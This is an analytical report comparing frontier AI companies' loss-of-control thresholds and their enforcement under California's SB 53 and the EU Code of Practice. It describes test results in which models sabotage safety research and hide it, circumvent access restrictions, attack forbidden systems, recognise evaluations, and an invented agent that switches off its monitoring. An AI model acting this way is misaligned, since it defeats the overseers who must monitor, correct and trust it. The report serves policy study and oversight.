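The company first has to decide whether finishing 60% of the projects amounts to an expert's impact. An expert might finish 90%, but Heron is faster and cheaper, and OpenAI allows for "relative strengths and weaknesses" in Tier 2. A reasonable team could put Heron in Tier 2 for autonomy.

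Heron's tier for deception is less clear. It deceived people only after explicit instructions, as in Tier 1, but flaws that survive expert review are an example from Tier 2. Twenty successes in 100 hardly count as "reliably" evading a monitor. OpenAI doesn't explain what to do when a model meets only one half of a tier's definition. Heron is in Tier 2 if either half is enough, and in Tier 1 if both are required.

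The choice of tier also depends on the safety margin. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. Suppose Heron's developer had defined "reliably" as a 25% success rate. With only 100 trials, Heron's true success rate against the monitor could plausibly be from about 13% to 29%. A cautious company would choose Tier 2, but a less cautious one could cite the same data to justify Tier 1.

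The choice would have few automatic consequences, because OpenAI's published framework attaches no particular safeguards to any loss-of-control tier. OpenAI promises to tailor safeguards to a model's capabilities and not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is too high. Heron's developer could therefore move the model up a tier without changing anything, if it thought the existing safeguards were good enough. The tier would mostly be useful to outsiders, who could see from it how the company had interpreted its own tests.

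### The Preparedness Framework

Under its older policy, OpenAI rates models in three main categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Only the High and Critical levels trigger concern.

For cybersecurity, the High and Critical levels match Tiers 2 and 3 of the new framework almost word for word, and the biological and chemical levels are very close. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in both categories, which suggests it would be in Tier 2 for each. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, which corresponds to Tier 3.

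No such conversion is possible for loss of control, because the self-improvement rating covers only part of it. OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models below High in self-improvement after testing, among other things, whether they could fix 41 real bugs from its research experiments and speed up the training of a small language model. These tests measure how well a model does AI research, but they provide little evidence of its ability to hide from a monitor.

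The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control. This is correct if it means that the framework has no separately rated category for loss of control, but OpenAI does report relevant tests. The GPT-5.6 card updates two "research" categories, undermining safeguards and sandbagging. In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute placed Sol in situations where a model had already begun to sabotage safety research. Sol continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it to the user.

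These results give the public a good deal of evidence about loss of control, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they amount to a High or Critical risk.

### The first allegation, over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, before the new framework existed. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. According to Midas, the Preparedness Framework required misalignment safeguards for a model with that rating, to prevent it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Midas said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

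OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that its policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests. Midas pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

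Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's own account of the case and names two other critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who also thought the wording was clear.

Calvin's point about timing is the strongest. Even if OpenAI's reading was honest, the company published the clarification together with the model that benefited from it. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, so OpenAI could have fixed the wording before releasing the model. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

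The same argument would be harder to make today, because OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is now the Frontier Governance Framework, which does not specifically promise misalignment safeguards for models with strong hacking skills. Whether or not OpenAI intended this, keeping the more detailed commitments in a different document makes its legal position safer.

### The missing tiers

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year, most recently by failing to publish a required assessment of loss of control for GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not published risk tiers in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 release in July or Astra in September. All three releases came after the new framework.

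OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the law. This explains why the system cards use the older ratings, but not where OpenAI reported the results of the loss-of-control assessment described in the newer document.

OpenAI's promise is weaker than some accounts suggest. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches. It did not expressly promise to publish a tier. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation and does not set out mitigations tier by tier, although Forlini describes a commitment to give each model a tier in all four categories, with different mitigations for each tier.

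OpenAI could therefore argue that the details are already in the cards. Astra's card has plenty of them:

- OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted the answer in a system they were not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did.
- When a warning or an access restriction blocked their way, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.
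- The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges that did not mention whether internet access was allowed. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to two in 500.

The card also gives reasons to be cautious about the good results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

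This information isn't enough to tell which tier OpenAI would choose. Astra follows restrictions better than Sol, which lowers the probability of harm, but it is harder to monitor, which could put it in a higher tier. It might belong in Tier 2 because it can evade several kinds of monitor when told to, or in Tier 1 if evading them "sometimes" is not enough for Tier 2. OpenAI has far more data than it publishes and is in a better position to decide.

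The exploratory status of the tiers is a weak excuse, because OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It makes no such claim about harmful manipulation, for which it describes its methods as early-stage.

SB 53 also creates a problem for OpenAI that does not depend on the word "details". A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, with each new frontier model. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under its framework, the summary should include the outcome. If it did not, it failed to follow its framework. OpenAI's best answer is probably that the outcome need not be a tier. It says in the Astra card that the alignment results made it confident in releasing the model despite the decline in monitorability, and it could cite that statement as the result.

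The Midas Project therefore has a good case that OpenAI disclosed too little, but a weaker one that the lack of a tier is itself illegal. Adding tiers to the Astra card would have settled the matter, but OpenAI had not done so by the end of September. None of the six updates listed in the card's change log up to 29 September mentions tiers.

That same week, OpenAI dropped the release of a newer Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization, Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. This is some evidence that OpenAI takes control problems seriously in release decisions. But the tiers describe what a model can do, and staying within scope depends on what it tends to do. A model could fail OpenAI's bar without moving up a tier, so the public might not have learned from a published tier why the company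 held this one back.

### A promise OpenAI wrote for itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe thresholds, but it doesn't prescribe the three tiers that OpenAI chose for loss of control. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune. If OpenAI had committed to reporting only its Preparedness ratings, Midas would have had little to complain about under the framework, though it could still have invoked the duty to publish summaries.

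The document includes the tiers because the Code requires them. Because OpenAI uses one text for both laws, California may be able to enforce them too. OpenAI could remove the tiers from its California framework by publishing a new version with a justification, but it would still need them for the AI Office.

This gives other developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks. A company that promised only to "consider" loss of control could release the same model with the same system card and face a much weaker accusation. Gallagher predicts that if developers write their own rules, those rules will converge on the weakest ones. He suggests copying financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

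Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, has argued that SB 53 may be stronger for not being prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Tier 3 is hard to measure, and a legislature would probably have done no better, which gives his view some support. But his argument is mainly about who should design the tests, and lawmakers could leave that to OpenAI while still requiring it to publish which tier it chose and why.

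## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI define the risk

Anthropic has one document for regulators and another for its own decisions, whereas OpenAI wrote one framework for both laws. Google DeepMind has a single framework, which defines its risks without referring to either law. xAI first used a score on an honesty test to define the risk. It has since rewritten its framework twice, each time bringing it closer to the legal texts.

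### METR's template

METR's example framework is a useful benchmark because METR wrote it to fit both the Code and SB 53. The version of 18 November 2025 copies the Code's definition of loss of control word for word, including the eight sources. It adds nothing to that definition from SB 53's control-evasion clause, but it adds a section on reporting risks from internal use, which SB 53 requires.

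METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either the Code of Practice or SB 53. It also doesn't believe that the template is state of the art or that following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels, and says the template is not what it would recommend "absent regulatory requirements".

The August 2025 version has two tiers for loss of control. The safeguards in each depend on what the company wants to do with the model.

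| | AI research tier | Sabotage tier |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Complete machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours, half the time, or more than double researchers' speed | Cause any of five outcomes inside an AI company |
| Safeguards during development | Security against most thieves and against the model copying itself out; disclosure of its research abilities to governments and the public | Security against the model copying itself out; training that does not reward sabotage; written reasoning that monitors can still read |
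| Before internal use | Limits on access; oversight of changes to code and data; a safety case that a governance board and an outside organisation approve | Monitoring of reasoning; minimal permissions; human oversight of high-stakes decisions; regular searches for sabotage; a public statement that the model has reached the tier |
| Before release | Monitoring of customers who use the model to develop AI | Joint work with customers in areas such as critical infrastructure; public tools for monitoring and control |

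The sabotage tier has five outcomes: a model breaks security to copy itself out, undermines safety research, makes its successors misaligned, subverts monitoring, or keeps unauthorised copies running inside the company.

Heron, the invented coding agent, is already in the AI research tier. It probably reaches the sabotage tier too, since it switched off its monitoring in three of 200 trials, though METR doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to qualify. Many of the safeguards apply before the company uses the model in-house, which suits loss-of-control risk because a model can sabotage its developer without being released to customers.

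### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation. It covers "AI sabotage and loss of control" alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and sets capability tiers for each. For its own decisions, the company uses an older, voluntary document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July.

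In a footnote to its voluntary policy, Anthropic declines to adopt SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It uses the term in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An accident that killed 60 people would exceed SB 53's threshold but fall far short of Anthropic's description.

In another respect, Anthropic's voluntary policy is broader than SB 53, because it covers sabotage that harms nobody at the time but makes a later catastrophe more likely. If Heron hid a flaw in its successor that raised the chance of a global disaster from 1% to 3%, Anthropic's policy would clearly cover it. SB 53 might cover it too, but someone would have to connect Heron's act to a single foreseeable incident, perhaps years later and involving a different model.

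California can require Anthropic to follow its compliance framework, but probably not its voluntary policy. SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to claims in either document.

Anthropic also uses the legal term when it addresses lawmakers. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would require developers to test for four kinds of risk, including "loss of control of AI systems". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't use that phrase, but it has two thresholds that cover similar risks, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research.

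### Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to loss of control is "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". An AI system crosses this threshold if:

- people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets;
- it has at least a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge";
- it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

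Anthropic's threshold depends on what a system could do if someone directed it towards sabotage, deliberately or by accident. A system can therefore cross it without being misaligned, despite the threshold's name.

The first condition concerns how people use the model. Heron might cross the threshold while helping to train its successor, but would not if it could only answer questions in a sealed test environment. This is sensible because access determines how much damage a model can do, and a company can lower the risk by taking access away. METR's tiers, by contrast, depend only on the model's abilities.

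The threshold is not numerical, and "plausible" is a low standard. Anthropic expects it to apply first to models that AI companies use extensively in-house, where a model might influence the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For misaligned AI, Anthropic plans to publish an account of its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It thinks the industry should meet a higher standard, with each developer making "a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it.

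Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were stricter. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace.

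Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it hasn't yet matched its competitors' safeguards and has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise it says it would "strongly consider" a pause but makes no commitment.

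Anthropic's argument about competition is a reasonable account of the incentives, but it doesn't release the company from the Code. As a signatory, Anthropic must hold back a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable. It might try to persuade the AI Office that competitors' behaviour affects what is acceptable, but it couldn't defend a release by saying it had never promised to pause. This is probably the most important practical difference between what the Code requires of Anthropic and what the company has promised in its own policy.

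### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The other threshold concerns models that do AI research, which the Code lists as a possible source of loss of control. Unlike the threshold for misaligned AI, it has numbers. A model can cross it in two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost;
- AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research.

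Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally improve AI 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would improve it 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

The July revision clarified that the threshold requires the overall pace of progress to rise. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, but AI systems doing research keep it at 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold isn't met because the trend hasn't changed. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and admits that this has been difficult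 to define in practice.

Heron is far below this threshold, since a model that completes 60% of eight-hour projects can't replace an entire research staff. But it has already reached METR's AI research tier. Two developers with identical models could therefore announce opposite results about whether their model had reached the threshold for AI research.

If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' propensities, and an outside review of its risk reports. These are sensible responses to a control problem. But the threshold measures only how much research AI can do or how fast the field is moving, so a company could double its pace and still have full control of its models.

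The first version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold closer to the Code's wording. It covered "autonomous replication", a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded the threshold to a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because it had concluded that these abilities would not by themselves require stronger safeguards.

### How Anthropic reports the risk

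Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is not numerical, so much depends on the risk reports the company publishes every three to six months. These cover its released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those Anthropic has already analysed. Each report estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is good enough.

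Sabotage was the first threat in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). Anthropic's assessment drew on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and tests of the model's alignment. Propensity was therefore a large part of the assessment, even though the threshold depends on capability and use.

In the section of that report on automated research, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR published one review of the report as it first received it and another that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the risk may still have been very low.

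Anthropic (2026) had already written in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

In a second report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document. A news story carried by Webull reported that Anthropic still believed its models were below the threshold for automated research, but was less confident than before. Its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models score too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

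The change from "very low" to "low" is hard for outsiders to interpret because Anthropic's policy doesn't assign probabilities to these words, and no particular safeguard depends on them. The rating is still informative because Anthropic had little to gain by raising it. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a report covers a model past the research threshold and omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. Below that threshold, outside review is mostly voluntary, though a trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors can request one.

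### Google DeepMind's level for stealth

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April. It uses the AI Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities" and, like the Code, has a category for harmful manipulation. But it doesn't use the term "loss of control", and nothing in it identifies it as Google's compliance document for either law.

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is a level called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches it when it is good enough at finding and using relevant details of the setting it runs in, and at getting around basic oversight, that without further safeguards the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". For example, Heron might work out that a monitoring program checks only one folder, and then do its forbidden work in another.

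Google DeepMind uses "cannot rule out" to decide when to start looking more closely, which is reasonable. OpenAI uses similar words about monitoring in its highest loss-of-control tier. They work less well there because the condition is too easily met to identify the most dangerous models.

The level is a "tracked" one, meaning that it marks risks of significant but not severe harm. For severe harm there are "critical" levels, and the two that concern misalignment both depend on AI research:

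- Google DeepMind has used the model to accelerate AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past;
- the model can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

A model that can undermine human control therefore counts as a severe risk only when it can also transform AI research. This makes some sense because a stealthy model that helps build its successors can sabotage far more than one that answers customers' emails. But a model can do a lot of damage without being exceptionally good at AI research. OpenAI had rated the GPT-5.6 models below High in self-improvement, and agents running on one of them still took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Google DeepMind's stealth level would presumably have applied to such agents, but its critical research levels probably would not have.

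Google DeepMind's response also depends on the kind of level reached. At the stealth level, it periodically assesses the remaining risk and may consider the model's propensities and the company's defences. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. At a critical level, it must also write a safety case. It recommends stronger security against theft and against the model copying itself out, on a scale from the research organisation RAND: level 3 for the first research level and level 4 for the second.

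Google DeepMind can also accept the risk at the stealth level if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This addresses the main weakness of capability thresholds, which is that equally capable models face the same restrictions whether or not they are inclined to evade oversight. But the framework doesn't specify what evidence is enough, and a model with strong situational awareness might recognise a test of its propensities.

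Google DeepMind's framework applies its rules on acceptable risk to releases and to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, but it does not make deployment safeguards a condition of "further development". If Heron's risk were unacceptable, the framework would bar the company from using Heron to train a successor but allow it to continue developing Heron itself. The Code requires signatories, including Google, to hold back development as well, so Google DeepMind could comply with its own framework and still not comply with the Code.

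The framework describes "early warning evaluations", tests that show how close a model is to a level, but it gives no pass marks for stealth or research. For research, Google DeepMind may also consider how much AI has sped up its own work. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new tracked levels an improvement but objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. The objection is strongest for stealth, where both the threshold and the exception for well-behaved models depend on internal judgement.

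### xAI's honesty score

xAI chose the most precise threshold of the three companies, and the one least connected to losing control. In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework with two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. To release a system, it required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK, as the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reported.

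MASK uses 1,000 questions to measure whether a model reports its beliefs faithfully under pressure to lie, according to *MASK* on the benchmark site LLM Stats. Suppose Heron believes that a product is faulty, but its instructions press it to promote the product. If a customer asks about faults and Heron answers that there are none, it is being dishonest. Under xAI's threshold, a model that lied in 499 of the 1,000 cases would have passed and one that lied in 501 would have failed, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

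The post slightly overstates its case in saying that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The Code lists deception as a source of loss of control, and a model that lies readily about other things might also lie to its overseers. But the test is a poor guide to whether people can direct a model. A model that lies because its instructions push it to is, in a sense, following them, and even a completely honest model could refuse to shut down and openly explain why. MASK also doesn't test whether a model evades monitoring, copies itself or resists retraining.

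The threshold also had little effect on xAI's first decision after publishing it. A week later, the company announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to a later addition to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI said it considered the risk low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and people would use it for coding, not as a general assistant.

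The first reason is fair and amounts to a capability threshold, since a weaker model can do less harm even if it lies. The second is unconvincing as an argument about loss of control, because a coding agent can run commands and change software, so it has more opportunity to escape supervision than a chatbot.

SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released the model, so the release did not break California law. A large developer that did the same with a frontier model today would risk violating SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks.

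xAI has since changed its approach. In its framework of 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with SB 53 and that the risks it covered included catastrophic risk as the act defines it, but were not limited to that. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) lists loss of control as a risk domain alongside harmful manipulation and offensive hacking, and cites the Code as its model. The 50% line belongs to the first of these three frameworks and may no longer apply.

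The June version also acknowledges that the domains may overlap. This helps in classifying a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, which could fall into either of two categories in OpenAI's framework.

Between those two versions, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treated loss of control as a matter of behaviour. xAI measured "safety-relevant behaviors" for malicious use and loss of control, and separately tested capabilities related to weapons, hacking and manipulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind first consider what a model can do, then how it behaves.

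### Capability thresholds and definitions of harm

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes capability thresholds as points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. The main advantage of these thresholds is that a company can test whether a model has reached them before anyone gets hurt. Heron's developer can only estimate the chance that it will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is SB 53's threshold. But the developer can test now whether Heron can get past a monitor, and can add a better monitor before giving it more access.

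A model can't use an ability it lacks, whatever it is inclined to do. Google DeepMind relies on this when it treats a model below all its capability levels as an acceptable risk. The argument depends on the tests being good enough to reveal what the model can do. A model might hide its abilities, but testers can train a copy to bring them out. There is no equally direct way to test how a model would behave when nobody is watching.

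Some of the companies' thresholds lack this advantage. Google DeepMind's first research level requires that AI progress has already accelerated, so the company might use a model for months before confirming that it had reached this level. Anthropic's rule is better in this respect, because it applies when the company observes that the rate of progress has doubled or expects that it will.

The main objection to capability thresholds is that a model can have the capabilities they measure and still remain under control. As models improve, every leading model may pass the same thresholds, including models that reliably stop when told to. The thresholds would then no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones, and companies would have to judge the risk from a model's propensities and their own safeguards. Anthropic's saturated tests suggest that this is already happening for AI research.

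This objection doesn't justify going back to defining the risk by harm, because a threshold such as SB 53's identifies which outcomes matter but doesn't measure how close a model is to causing one. A score for behaviour isn't enough by itself either, as xAI's first framework illustrates. It makes more sense for companies to use capability to decide when a model needs close scrutiny, and then evidence about propensities and safeguards to decide whether to go ahead.

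Anthropic and Google DeepMind already work roughly like this, but neither has published a number for the second step, where the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. One company might accept Heron's failure rate of three in 200 while the other rejects it, and an outsider couldn't predict from their frameworks which company would accept it.

The table compares the thresholds in each company's policy with METR's tiers. None of them measures harm directly, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind use possible harm to explain which abilities matter.

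| Threshold | What it measures | Is there a number? | Whose wording does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Capability, together with the model's access and how far people rely on it | No | Neither law |
| Anthropic: automated research | Capability, or the pace of AI progress | Yes: replacing research staff at up to five times the cost, or double the rate of progress | Neither law |
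| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness | Capability, with an exception based on propensity | No | Neither law |
| Google DeepMind: AI research | Capability, or acceleration that has already happened | No | Neither law |
| xAI: honesty score (August 2025) | Propensity | Yes: dishonesty below 50% on MASK | Neither law, though later frameworks refer to SB 53 (December 2025) and the Code (June 2026) |
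| METR: AI research tier | Capability | Yes: 50% success on eight-hour projects, or more than double researchers' speed | Neither law, though METR's general definition of loss of control copies the Code |
| METR: sabotage tier | Capability | No | Neither law, with the same general definition from the Code |

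## Who decides whether a definition applies

Under both the Code and SB 53, the developer is the first to decide whether a definition applies. It sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether an event is serious enough to report. Suppose Heron, the invented coding agent, switches off its monitoring during real work. Its developer must decide whether this moves Heron into a higher tier, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether the event is a reportable incident. Letting the developer judge first makes sense because it knows more about Heron than anyone else, but it also has a financial interest in all three decisions.

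When it is unclear whether a definition applies, companies don't always decide in their own favour. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that OpenAI reported an incident to the EU that the AI Act may not have required it to report. If a company misjudges, the AI Office has several ways to find out and overrule it. California has fewer ways to do this, and most depend on someone outside government raising a concern.

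### What the AI Office sees

A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can submit the model report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version on time. The public gets at most summaries of these documents, but the AI Office gets both unredacted, unless national security law requires the company to remove something from the model report.

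The model report must explain why the company decided to go ahead. It includes test results, samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and any reports from outside evaluators. If Heron's developer decided that three monitoring failures in 200 trials were acceptable, an official could read the figure and the reasoning and disagree with the decision.

However, the AI Office doesn't approve models before release, so Heron might already have customers by then. The model report is also less useful for policing incidents. A company that decides an event isn't a serious incident doesn't file an incident report, so the AI Office has to learn about it some other way.

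### Outside evaluators

The Code requires outside testing before release unless the model is "similarly safe" or the company can't find qualified evaluators. In the second case, the company must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators for loss-of-control risk may be in short supply, because few organisations test for sabotage or deception. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute do much of the outside testing that developers cite. Developers also choose their evaluators and have a lot of control over what they see and for how long.

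Even a respected evaluator can depend heavily on the company it is investigating. The inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read more than 70,000 messages that the agents had exchanged. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Their findings were still unflattering to OpenAI, so the free access evidently did not secure a favourable report, but a company with more to hide could refuse to provide free access.

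SB 53 doesn't require outside testing at all. A large developer could apparently disclose that it used no outside assessors and still comply.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws on auditors that California passed in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations, and the state must certify them by January 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

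StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements", but the two laws seem to regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Illinois went further in July by requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers.

### From an alert to a fine

The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, which has had 60 members since 1 June 2026. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It does not have to wait for an incident or accept the developer's own risk tiers. If the experts suspect a problem but lack evidence, a third of them can ask the Commission to demand documents from the company.

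The Commission can also act without an alert. It has had the following powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether a provider complies | Yes, including requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary | When the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
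| Require a provider to reduce a risk | When an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When "necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Fine a provider | For an intentional or negligent breach, including a misleading answer to a request | None |

Under this wording, the Commission needs an evaluation to order safeguards but not to order a recall. That looks like a drafting accident, and the Commission would surely want strong evidence before taking a major model off the market. In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesperson told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

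Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Her remarks suggest that the AI Office is checking how well the companies can detect a loss of control, as well as what happened in particular incidents.

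Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. A team of that size can't repeat every developer's tests, so it will probably have to concentrate on a few models and rely on what companies submit for the rest.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

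Because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, a developer that adopted a reasonable but mistaken reading of "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" would have a decent defence against a fine. The developer would still have to fix the model if the Commission ordered it to. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so it would make the final decision on what the definition means in law.

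### What OES can do with a report

In California, OES must review the incident reports that developers send. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too, but OES doesn't have to review those reports. OES can pass a developer's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) does not authorize OES to demand a company's logs, test a model or order a developer to stop. If Heron's developer decides that an event is not reportable, OES may never learn that the question arose.

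OES's one real power over the definition of an incident is to designate, by regulation, a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to SB 53's reporting rules. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat a breach of that standard as a breach of SB 53. The developer must still have a safety framework and publish its risk assessments.

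A company that chose this option would report incidents under the federal definition instead of SB 53's four kinds, and the federal standard doesn't have to require a report to California. OES would have to judge what counts as equivalent. For example, a federal rule might require reports of every serious hack by an AI agent but not mention models that deceive their developers. That rule would be stricter than SB 53 for the Hugging Face intrusion and looser for a model that faked its logs.

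Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OES may not have to wait for one, since a federal guidance document can qualify.

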